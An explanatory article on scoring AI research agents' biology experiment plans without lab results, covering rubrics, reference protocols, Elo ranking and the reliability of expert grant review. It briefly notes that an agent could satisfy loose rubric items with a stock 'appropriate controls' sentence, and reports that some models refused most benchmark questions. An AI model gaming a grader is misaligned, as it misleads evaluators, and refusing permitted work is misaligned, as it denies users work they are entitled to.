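# Evaluating AI research agents in biology without wet-lab results: what plan-quality scores can and cannot show

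## What is judged when no experiment has been run

A plan-quality score is a number that a grader gives to a written experimental plan before anyone carries it out. The grader may be a biologist or a language model, and often works from a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or unmet. Scientists have long judged each other's plans this way, for instance when they review grant proposals. AI systems now write plans in biology faster than laboratories can test them, so many plans can be judged only by their text. Hasib, Jo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 papers in *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* and warned that stand-in measures such as novelty scores may not track scientific value or real-world reproducibility.

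Research agents write the plans. These are AI systems that carry out several steps of research by themselves, such as searching the literature, forming a hypothesis and designing a test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as a language model with a goal and a set of tools, which breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel and corrects errors as it goes. DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, criticises them and refines them through a tournament (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026). Robin and Kosmos both combine literature search with data analysis, according to the short descriptions in *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (2026), and Robin does so around experiments that human researchers perform. Biomni, from a team led by Stanford University,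 turns a plain-language request into a whole research workflow, according to Ling's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

An experimental plan states a question, a hypothesis, the steps of the experiment, its controls and how the researcher will interpret the results. Suppose, for example, that an agent proposes that compound X reduces fat build-up in liver cells. Its plan is to grow human liver cells in the wells of a plastic plate, feed them a fatty acid so that they fill with fat droplets, add X, wait two days, stain the droplets with a fluorescent dye and measure how brightly they glow.

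The rest of the plan helps the researcher interpret the glow. It tests X at six concentrations, because chance rarely produces an effect that grows steadily with the dose. Some control wells receive only the solvent that carries X. Others receive no fatty acid, which shows how low the glow can go, and others receive a drug already known to reduce fat, which shows that the method can detect a reduction. Each condition fills three wells, and the researcher repeats the whole experiment on three separate days with fresh cells, because one error can affect every well on a plate. A count of living cells shows whether X is toxic. The plan states in advance that X counts as active if fat per living cell falls by at least 30% on all three days, at a dose that leaves at least 90% of the cells alive.

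### Why the results are missing

Even this small plan would take someone weeks, because cells need time to grow and, as Google DeepMind notes, automation cannot speed up their growth. Biology is usually contrasted with mathematics. According to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a computer can often check a candidate mathematical solution as soon as it exists, at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent in biology therefore cannot try everything and keep what works.

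Robotic laboratories can help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou of Stanford says that the experiments that can be automated are still mostly certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

Hall was reporting on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, published in September 2026. In it, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many heavy users of AI, so the figures could overstate the backlog among scientists at large. The figures also don't show how many of the untested hypotheses are worth testing. Even so,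 the literature follows a similar pattern. In the papers that Hasib and colleagues collected, up to July 2025, many systems generated hypotheses but fewer tested them, and most of the testing was done on a computer.

Some experiments are too dangerous to run, even with enough laboratory space. If a safety evaluator wants to know whether an agent could plan work on a dangerous pathogen, carrying out the plan could cause the harm the evaluator is worried about. Hasib and colleagues list dual-use risk, the risk that research serves harmful ends as well as good ones, among the limits on what a research system should attempt. The evaluator has to judge the written plan, or test the agent on something harmless and argue that the finding carries over.

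### From plan to discovery

A written plan leads to an established finding only if six conditions hold. The question has to matter, the design has to be able to answer it, someone has to be able to carry out the steps, they have to do it well, the hypothesis has to be true, and the result has to replicate, meaning that others get it again when they repeat the work. A reader who has only the plan can judge some of these conditions much better than others.

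| Link in the chain | What a reader can check in the text | What the text cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question matters | Whether fat in liver cells bears on a disease, and whether someone has already answered the question | Whether the answer changes later research |
| The design can answer it | Controls, doses, replicates, toxicity check, decision rule | Whether the dye and the cells behave as the plan assumes |
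| The steps can be carried out | Missing steps, impossible quantities, equipment the laboratory lacks | Whether X dissolves and the cells tolerate the procedure |
| The steps are carried out well | Only whether the plan includes checks that would expose a bad run | The quality of the actual run |
| The hypothesis is true | How well it fits what biologists already know | Whether X reduces fat |
| The result replicates | Whether the plan includes enough independent repeats | Whether another laboratory gets the same result |

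Readers can judge a plan's design most reliably, because they can spot a missing control without running the experiment. They can also judge its importance, but that judgement can be badly wrong. The journal *Nature* rejected Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's finding that a chemical change to RNA reduces the body's immune reaction to it, and two of the main COVID-19 vaccines later depended on that finding.

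Feasibility is hard to judge from a written protocol because part of laboratory skill is tacit, such as knowing how to get a cell line to grow. Google DeepMind points out that general models lack this knowledge because people rarely write it down. A fluent protocol may therefore fail for a reason that does not appear in its text. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) calls for evaluating more than plausible wording, including whether the biological intent is preserved in a workflow that a laboratory can execute, test and revise.

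The experiment as run can also differ from the plan. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a researcher commands, the conditions the experiment realises and the conditions the instruments observe. The liver-cell plan may call for 10 micromolar of X, but if much of the compound sticks to the plastic, the cells are exposed to far less, and the dye measures their response to that lower dose. The paper is about automated laboratories, but the distinction also applies to experiments done by hand.

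Even a well-run assay (a laboratory measurement such as the dye test) shows whether a result occurred but does not test the agent's explanation for it, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out. For example, if the agent predicted that X would speed up the burning of fat, the glow would fall even if X instead stopped the cells from taking in the fatty acid.

Some arithmetic shows how much the unreadable links can weigh. Suppose that a set of plans passes every check a reader can make. Suppose also that the laboratory runs 80% of them well, that one hypothesis in five is true, that a good run always gives the right answer, and that nine in ten of the positive results replicate. These numbers are invented. The chance that a given plan leads to a replicated positive finding is then

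0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144,

or about one in seven. The largest loss comes from false hypotheses, and a false hypothesis need not be a fault in the plan.

### What counts as success

An unqualified statement that an agent's plans "succeed" could mean several things, and the same invented numbers give a very different success rate for each. A laboratory could carry out all 100 of 100 such plans. Eighty would give a trustworthy answer, yes or no. Sixteen would confirm their hypothesis, and others could repeat about 14 of those results. If success means a useful treatment, more work is needed. Nature Asia (2026) notes that the treatments Robin helped to identify would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

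A sound plan can lead to a result that refutes its hypothesis, and someone who counts only confirmed hypotheses would record that plan as a failure. In the liver-cell experiment, fat per living cell might stay level across all six doses while the known drug lowers it as expected. The known drug's effect shows that the method worked, so the unchanged fat level is evidence against X at those doses, and the laboratory can turn to something else.

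A poor plan can also seem to confirm a false hypothesis. Suppose the plan omits the toxicity check and its rule uses the total glow in the well. An untreated well of 10,000 cells, each holding 5 units of fat, gives 50,000 units. If X is a poison that kills 40% of the cells and leaves the fat in the survivors unchanged, the treated well gives 30,000 units. That 40% drop exceeds the 30% threshold, and repeating the experiment would not expose the error because X would kill cells each time.

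Outcomes are therefore an imperfect standard for plans, which is the best argument for judging plans directly. Xu and colleagues point out that when a system learns from a single reward, a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower it, so the reward alone cannot show whether the choice or the execution needs fixing. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) makes a similar case for research agents in general, and asks evaluators to judge each choice in the context in which the agent made it. A careful reader can judge the liver-cell plan this way but cannot find out about X.

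Refuted hypotheses also have value. Google DeepMind borrows Karl Popper's view of science as conjectures and refutations, in which ruling out ideas is half of the work. A wrong idea can also lead a researcher to look where nobody has looked. If X raised fat at low doses, the hypothesis would be wrong, but the dose series would have revealed an effect worth explaining.

This argument has limits, which matter when agents produce thousands of hypotheses. Researchers learn from a refutation only if the experiment could have supported the hypothesis and somebody had reason to take it seriously. Refuting a hypothesis that no biologist found plausible takes just as many weeks at the bench and usually changes nobody's mind. The usefulness of wrong hypotheses is therefore a reason to value good design, but it doesn't justify carelessness about which hypotheses to test.

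### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, because they also score qualities they cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the vocabulary that is still the most useful here, and gives "ability to plan experiments" as one example of such a quality.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a score. If one biologist gives the liver-cell plan 8 out of 10 and an equally qualified colleague gives it 4, the score depends heavily on who graded it. A score is also unreliable if one grader marks the same plan twice and gives it different marks. Low reliability limits how well a score can predict outcomes. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 caps that correlation at about 0.71. High reliability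 does not guarantee that a score is correct, because two graders can agree when both have overlooked the same problem, such as a missing toxicity check.

A test has *content validity* if its items are a fair sample of the subject it covers. A rubric for the liver-cell plan with nine items on background literature and one on controls would be a poor sample of what makes a cell experiment sound. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the whole domain and then sample from it systematically. This is hard to do in biology because part of the domain is tacit skill that nobody has listed.

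*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. A high mark might reflect good design, or it might reflect length, confident prose and familiar terms. Cronbach and Meehl describe a data-interpretation test whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. They recommend changing something on purpose and watching the score, which is easy to do with a plan. Deleting the toxicity check should lower the mark, while polishing the prose without altering the design should not change it. Cronbach and Meehl also say that if coaching raises the score without improving the underlying ability, the test is a poor measure of that ability.

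*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts an outcome observed later. To measure it, an evaluator would score, say, 50 plans like the liver-cell one, have a laboratory carry them all out, and calculate the correlation between scores and outcomes. Comparing the scores with experts' marks given at the same time instead measures what Cronbach and Meehl call *concurrent validity*. If the experts' marks don't predict outcomes, a model grader's scores could match them closely and still have no predictive validity.

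The evaluator also has to choose which outcome the score should predict. A score that captures only design ought to predict whether the experiment gives an interpretable answer, but there is much less reason to expect it to predict whether X works. A weak correlation with positive results is therefore hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl offer three explanations for any failed prediction of this kind: the score may not measure plan quality, the theory that links good plans to positive results may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a bad test. They also warn that an outcome measure is sometimes no more valid than the test it is supposed to check, which could easily be true of a single run of a dye assay.

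Shepard (2016) describes a consensus that validity is a single concept that depends on the proposed use of a score, whereas earlier writers defined separate types of validity for separate tests. Cronbach and Meehl had already come close to this view, writing that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A laboratory might use plan-quality scores to catch liver-cell plans that lack a toxicity check, or to pick the ten compounds out of 200 most likely to reduce fat. Evidence that the scores catch bad designs would not be evidence that they can pick compounds.

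## How a plan is turned into a score

A grader can mark a plan against a list of criteria, or compare it with a reference protocol or another plan. With any of these methods, the score depends on who writes the criteria, what the grader sees, how much each item counts and how the marks are combined.

### Adding up points

In a weighted rubric, each criterion carries a number of points. The grader decides whether the plan meets each criterion, adds up the points for those it meets and divides by the total available. If criterion *i* carries *wᵢ* points, and *mᵢ* is 1 when the plan meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

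score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

A biologist might write the rubric below for the liver-cell plan. Version A, the plan from the previous section, cites no earlier work on compound X. Version B reviews the literature thoroughly but has no solvent-only wells. It compares the treated cells with cells that received neither X nor solvent.

| Criterion | Points | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why fat in liver cells matters for disease | 2 | 2 | 2 |
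| Cites earlier work on X or similar compounds | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tests at least five concentrations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Includes solvent-only wells | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Includes a drug known to reduce fat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counts living cells | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repeats the experiment on three days with fresh cells | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States in advance what counts as active | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **17** | **17** |

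Both versions score 17/20, or 85%, but Version B's fault could ruin the experiment, while Version A's is easy to fix by looking up the earlier work before the experiment starts. If the researcher makes the higher doses in Version B by adding more of the same solution of X, the cells also receive more solvent. If the solvent itself lowers the fat in the cells without killing them, fat will fall steadily as the dose rises and the cell count will stay normal on all three days, so the results could meet Version B's decision rule even if X did nothing.

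### Expert rubrics on a large scale

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a benchmark from OpenAI and the company Tacit Labs, applies this arithmetic to 750 tasks. The tasks cover seven workflows: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation to the clinic, and communication. Only some of the tasks therefore involve planning an experiment. A group of 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, wrote the tasks and their rubrics. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

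Each criterion must cover a single claim, calculation or decision that the grader can mark from the response alone. This should make the marking more consistent, but it rules out criteria that can't be judged from the text, such as whether the dye works in the liver cells.

Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review before it entered the benchmark. Among other things, reviewers checked that every rubric requirement appeared in the question. They also required either a verifiable correct answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. These checks guard against arbitrary marking, but the second requirement probably also removes many questions on which good biologists disagree, which are common in research.

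A separate group of 453 outside experts then rated the finished tasks. They had 12 years of experience on average, and 97% held a doctorate. Of these experts, 98.3% agreed that the tasks were realistic, 98.1% that they tested the right skills, 96.5% that they were well grounded, and 96.6% that they were useful for assessing models. The share who strongly agreed about realism is 86.8% in the paper but 90.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

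These ratings are good evidence of content validity but no evidence of predictive validity, because the reviewers judged the tasks and did not carry out any of the models' plans. Liu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether benchmark scores are linked to results in working laboratories.

The model receives the question and any attached files and gives one answer, with no chance to ask for clarification. An automated grader marks each criterion separately. Liu and colleagues describe checking these marks against experts' marks but give no figures. They then calculate each model's mean score, which is the average share of points it earns across tasks, and its pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earns at least 70% of the points.

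A model's mean score can be much higher than its pass rate. In the June 2026 tests, GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences, had the highest mean score of five models, at 57.6%, but its pass rate was only 36.1%. GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 51.9% and a pass rate of 25.7%. GPT-Rosalind's answers were often partly correct. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind had a pass rate of 30.7% on design and optimisation, the workflow closest to experimental planning.

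More recent scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but does not specify which of the two measures it uses. The best result rose after June by less than three percentage points if these are mean scores, or by 24 if they are pass rates. In a footnote, OpenAI also calls the benchmark "LifeSciBench Gold v1", which may be a different set of tasks. According to the same footnote, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no scores because they refused most of the questions. All these scores predate the models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026.

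### Making critical items compulsory

Real rubrics can also give few points to important controls. One LifeSciBench task is about whether a set of three gene markers suits a study of the mouse hippocampus. Liu and colleagues print about half of the rubric's more than 50 criteria. Among those, a response earns 2 points for recommending a tissue that should stain, 2 for recommending one that should not, and 4 for naming the best method for selecting regions of the image. A response could leave out both control tissues and still earn about 90% of the printed points.

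Giving essential items more points only partly solves this problem. Version B of the liver-cell plan meets every criterion except one, so it falls below a 70% pass mark only if that criterion carries more than 30% of the points. A rubric can have at most three items that large, since four would exceed 100%. The liver-cell plan has at least four essential items: the solvent-only wells, the cell count, the known drug and the independent repeats.

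Supporters of rubrics can reply that critical items should be compulsory, so that a plan fails if it misses any of them. The evaluator then multiplies the weighted score by 1 if the plan meets every compulsory item and by 0 if it doesn't. If solvent-only wells are compulsory, version A keeps its 85% and version B gets 0. A biologist would judge the plans in much the same way, because thorough background reading can't make up for a result that nobody can interpret. Compulsory items seem right for familiar experiments with well-known fatal flaws, and rubrics that only add up points should include them.

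Compulsory items do make grading errors more costly. Suppose a grader marks each item correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. A flawless plan then gets through ten compulsory items with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so the grader wrongly rejects about four flawless plans in ten. With three compulsory items the figure is about one in seven. An evaluator who uses this method should keep the list short and have a second grader check the rejections.

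The wording of a compulsory item also matters more. If X dissolves directly in the liquid the cells grow in, there is no separate solvent to control for, but a grader who applies "includes solvent-only wells" literally will fail the plan. A fairer criterion would be that the plan can separate the effect of X from that of anything added with it. But graders would then have to reason about the design instead of looking for a phrase, and they would be more likely to disagree. If the wording is too loose, an agent can satisfy it with a stock sentence promising "appropriate controls".

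A list also covers only the flaws its writer thought of. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, notes that published studies often have faults nobody could fully specify in advance. In some of its tasks, the model therefore gets no checklist and has to work out why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from a review. Version A of the liver-cell plan could have such a fault. If X stays in the cells and absorbs the light the dye gives off, the glow will fall as the dose rises, even though the fat hasn't changed. Version A would then give the wrong answer despite meeting every rubric item that concerns the experiment itself.

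### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Writing expert rubrics takes a lot of skilled labour, so some researchers extract criteria from published papers instead. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, and built a second set from the journal *Nature Mental Health*. Most of this evidence comes from outside laboratory biology, but the method could work on any paper that describes an experiment.

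A language model extracts from the paper a short statement of the research idea and the study's full plan. The extracted plan is then turned into a list of yes/no questions. The model being tested sees only the idea and writes its own plan. A grader model then answers each question about the tested model's plan.

The questions fall into five sections: introduction; key literature; methods; initial experimental design; and resources, compliance and ethics. A plan's score for a section is the share of that section's questions answered "yes", and its overall score is the plain average of the five section scores. Huang and colleagues average the overall scores across all the papers to get the model's score.

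Averaging the section scores gives individual questions different weights. Suppose a rubric has ten questions on methods and two on ethics. Each section makes up a fifth of the score, so each methods question is worth 2 percentage points and each ethics question is worth 10. A plan therefore loses as much for missing one ethics question as for missing five methods questions. That ratio depends only on how many questions each section contains, not on anyone's view of what matters in the study.

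With a minimal prompt, GPT-5 scored 62.0% overall, the best of the eight models in the study. It did better on methods (70.9%) than on literature (47.7%). Because the questions test whether a plan mentions certain things, longer plans have more chances to earn a "yes". Huang and colleagues varied the length limit, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when they could write more. GPT-5 stayed ahead when all the models had to be brief, so length does not explain its lead. Length could still explain part of the difference between plans closer in quality.

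### Valid alternatives

A rubric built from one paper can penalise a sound plan for differing from that paper. Suppose the source paper on liver cells used a fluorescent dye, and three of the five methods questions are about the choice of dye, the staining time and how to measure the glow. A plan might instead propose breaking the cells open and using a chemical test to measure triglyceride, the main form of stored fat. This method is also sound, and it avoids the problem of X absorbing the dye's light. But a grader who applies the rubric correctly must still answer "no" to all three questions, so the plan's methods score drops from 100% to 40% and its overall score falls by 12 percentage points.

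Huang and colleagues saw this problem and tried to limit the questions to high-level choices that any reasonable plan should address. Eight AI researchers, each looking at one paper, rated how well the questions covered the essential parts of a plan, and the average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for every section. That result is encouraging, but it shows only that the experts thought the rubrics covered what was essential. The rubrics could still include several things that are not essential.

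One of the published examples seems to have this fault. The source paper studies how much jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, reduce the accuracy of the model's answers. One yes/no question is whether the plan examines how this loss varies with task difficulty. GPT-5's plan proposed a related comparison of long and short reasoning, to see whether jailbreaks do more harm on problems with several steps, but the grader marked it "no". The paper's analysis of difficulty was a good idea, but a plan could probably be sound without it.

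These penalties are largest for the plans that differ most from the source paper, so a conventional plan tends to score higher than an original one of equal quality. This bias is awkward in a score for research agents, because people hope these agents will propose experiments nobody has thought of.

Published papers have other weaknesses as a standard. A paper describes the study its researchers ended up with, perhaps after several failed attempts, so the rubric may include steps that nobody could have foreseen at the start. If the researchers forgot a toxicity check, the rubric will probably lack one too. Similar problems can arise whenever criteria come from a single source. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LABBench2) tied 20 to 22 yes/no criteria per task to what a laboratory had actually decided. Goel and colleagues train models using rubrics extracted from papers.

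An evaluator can reduce the problem by describing what a step has to achieve. "Measures fat in a way that X cannot distort" covers both the dye and the chemical test, whereas "stains the cells with a fluorescent dye" covers only the dye. Some Idea2Plan questions are flexible in this way, such as one that accepts a particular paper "or similar work". It would also help to draw on several papers that studied the same question in different ways, because a step that appears in all of them is more likely to be essential. As with compulsory items, broader wording leaves more to the grader's judgement.

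Another option is to narrow the question until only one answer fits. In one LifeSciBench task, the model has to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a carrier molecule. The instructions fix the order of the pieces, the lengths of the matching sequences and the way the ends overlap, so the rubric can list the sequences the model should give. This makes the grading fair, but the task writer has already made many of the decisions a researcher would face.

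### Comparison with a reference protocol

Earlier evaluators compared a model's steps directly with those of an existing protocol. A well-known example is BioPlanner (O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023). As *ProtoMed-LLM* (Yi, Lim and Yoon, 2024) summarises it, a model first converts a written protocol into pseudocode, a list of laboratory actions laid out like a computer program. The model being tested then receives the available actions and writes its own pseudocode, and software measures how closely the two versions match.

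One of BioPlanner's measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the reference protocol for the liver cells has seven steps: plate the cells, add the fatty acid, add X, wait, stain, count the living cells, and measure the glow. A plan that omits the cell count and a plan that adds a harmless rinse both have a distance of 1, although only the first has a serious flaw. Yi and colleagues note that such measures agree only modestly with human judgement, which is unsurprising given cases like this.

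Their own framework, also known as ProtocoLLM, replaced much of this matching with a model grader. The tested model and GPT-4 each convert the same protocol into pseudocode, using a fixed list of actions such as transfer, centrifuge and wait. Llama-3, a model from Meta, then compares the two versions and gives marks from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance, precision and coverage. Each final mark is an average weighted by the probability that Llama-3 assigns to each number. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to a mark of 3, 0.6 to a mark of 4 and 0.3 to a mark of 5, the result is

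(0.1 × 3) + (0.6 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) = 4.2.

The tested model starts with a complete protocol, so the task measures translation more than planning. When GPT-4's version is the reference, a model could lose marks for avoiding one of GPT-4's mistakes. Yi and colleagues also tried using the original protocol as the reference, which removes that problem but still ties the score to one way of doing the experiment. Both frameworks are now mainly of historical interest.

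### Questions with a checkable answer

LABBench2 avoids reference plans by using tasks with answers that are easier to check. For its 125 protocol questions, an expert takes a real protocol and introduces an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would clearly make the experiment fail. The model receives the altered protocol and a description of the failed result, and has to name the one intended error. This is much easier than noticing a flaw in its own plan, because the model is told that an error exists and what effect it had. A high score shows that a model can troubleshoot, which is only part of planning.

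Laurent and colleagues use software to grade tasks that have many correct answers. In some, the model designs primers, short strands of DNA that mark where a copying reaction should start. The software simulates the reaction with those primers and checks whether it copies the right stretch of DNA. Another 14 tasks require a complete plan for cloning, which here means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule. The model writes the plan in a simple formal language, and the software simulates each step. A design passes if it works in the simulation, even if an expert would have chosen a very different one.

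This is the best available way to handle valid alternatives, but it covers only a small part of biology. The rules for cutting and joining DNA are simple enough to program. Simulating how liver cells respond to an unfamiliar compound is far harder, and a reliable simulation might make the experiment unnecessary. Laurent and colleagues leave tasks with several valid plans or partly correct approaches to future work.

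### Ranking plans against each other

A grader can also compare two plans and choose the better one, without a rubric or a reference. This avoids some disagreements about scale. A strict grader might give two plans 4 and 6 out of 10 while a lenient one gives them 7 and 9, but both prefer the second plan. Google's Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament of such comparisons.

A common way to turn such choices into numbers is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. Every plan starts with the same rating, often 1,200. Before plan A meets plan B, the system calculates A's expected result from their current ratings, *R*_A and *R*_B:

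*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's new rating is

*R*_A′ = *R*_A + *K*(*S*_A − *E*_A),

where *S*_A is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a draw. The constant *K* sets how far one comparison can move a rating.

Suppose plan A has a rating of 1,200, plan B has 1,300 and *K* is 32. A's expected result is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If the grader prefers A, A's rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, to 1,220.5, and B's falls by the same amount to 1,279.5. If the grader prefers B, B gains only about 11.5 points, because it was already expected to win. With enough comparisons, a plan that keeps winning rises until its rating matches its results. The grader doesn't need to compare every pair, which helps because 100 plans make 4,950 pairs.

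The ratings rank plans within one pool but don't measure their quality on an absolute scale. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. If all 100 liver-cell plans lacked a cell count, one of them would still rank first. A plan rated 1,400 in a weak pool could also be worse than one rated 1,300 in a strong pool.

Idea2Plan illustrates how a model can usually beat others without its plans being good. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each outscored the older models on more than 90% of the papers, which would make them look close to perfect in a table of wins. With the minimal prompt, however, their average scores were only 62.0% and 56.7%. These comparisons come from rubric scores, not from a grader choosing between plans.

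A single rating can also hide the reasons for a preference. Suppose plan A has better controls than plan B, plan B is easier to carry out than plan C, and plan C addresses a more important question than plan A. If those differences stand out most in each pair, the grader may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Repeated comparisons would then give the three plans similar ratings, even though each has a different strength.

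An evaluator can make different pools more comparable by adding the same few plans to each. If version A of the liver-cell plan is in every pool, the evaluator can report how often a new plan beats it. Someone still has to decide on other grounds whether version A is good enough to run.

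## How reliable expert review is as the standard

All of these scoring methods rely on experts, who write the rubrics and reference protocols. Evaluators also usually validate a model grader by comparing its marks with experts' marks. The value of that comparison depends on how well experts agree with each other and predict experimental results.

The longest record of scientists scoring biomedical research before anyone does it comes from grant applications, especially those to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scoring a grant application is similar to scoring a plan for one experiment, although an application covers several years of work and reviewers also score the applicant. Grant reviewers judge feasibility and forecast outcomes, as *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out, whereas journal reviewers assess finished work.

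### How far reviewers agree

At least three assigned reviewers write a critique of each NIH application and score its overall impact from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The review group then discusses roughly the better-scoring half of the applications, every member gives each of these a final score, and NIH averages those scores, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

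In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement on the quality of the applications in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. For example, two biologists might both notice that the liver-cell plan lacks solvent-only wells, but one might take off one point and the other four.

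Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it did not bring separate panels into agreement with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels. A group of experts asked to agree on a mark for each plan could therefore agree closely on marks that a second group would not reproduce.

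Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected to reading Pier's result as proof that peer review is arbitrary. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals. The reliability of an average score from *n* reviewers is

reliability = *V*_plans / (*V*_plans + *V*_reviewers / *n*),

where *V*_plans is the variance in the true quality of the plans and *V*_reviewers is the variance of individual reviewers' scores around it. Suppose *V*_plans is 1 and *V*_reviewers is 2. One reviewer then has a reliability of 0.33 and the average of three has 0.60. Now discard the weaker plans, so that *V*_plans falls to 0.1. The same reviewers, judging just as carefully, have a reliability of 0.05 alone and 0.13 as a group of three. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

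Erosheva and colleagues then measured reliability over the full range of quality, using 2,076 NIH applications and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability just above 0.6 in both sets. The estimate fell to zero when they kept less than about the top 69% of NIH applications by score.

That last result probably overstates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which bunches the averages together however much the applications really differ. In Pier's study, different reviewers chose the applications. Restriction of range is still a good reason to expect low agreement in Pier's study, and with so few ratings the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14.

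*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) also found low agreement, with a somewhat wider range of applications and many more reviewers. It used 48 NIH applications. Half had won funding at the first attempt, and half were early versions that NIH turned down before funding a revision. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three applications, so every application had about 26 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 and that it takes 12 to reach 0.5. The reviewers worked alone, and the sample still left out applications that never won funding.

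The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers four Norwegian funders. Most of its data come from a research council that funds every field, and the other three support medicine and health.

| Study | Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all eventually funded | 0 | 0 (three reviewers) |
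| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded, half in an earlier unfunded version | about 0.08, calculated from the next column | 0.2 (three reviewers) |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (three reviewers) |
| Erosheva and colleagues, American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72, full range | 0.37 | 0.64 (three reviewers) |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 at four funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (between three and five reviewers) |

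Which row applies to AI-written plans depends on how much the plans differ. If some are nonsense, experts will probably agree about those. If one strong model wrote them all and they are equally polished, agreement may be closer to the top of the table.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that adjusting every score for its reviewer's general severity would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, so choosing or training reviewers differently probably won't remove much of it. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may see more issues on which informed people differ, or they may receive the most complicated applications.

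### Whether scores predict what a grant produces

The evidence most favourable to expert review is a 2015 analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. The link held among applicants with similar publication records, previous grants and institutions, so the applicants' reputations alone do not explain it.

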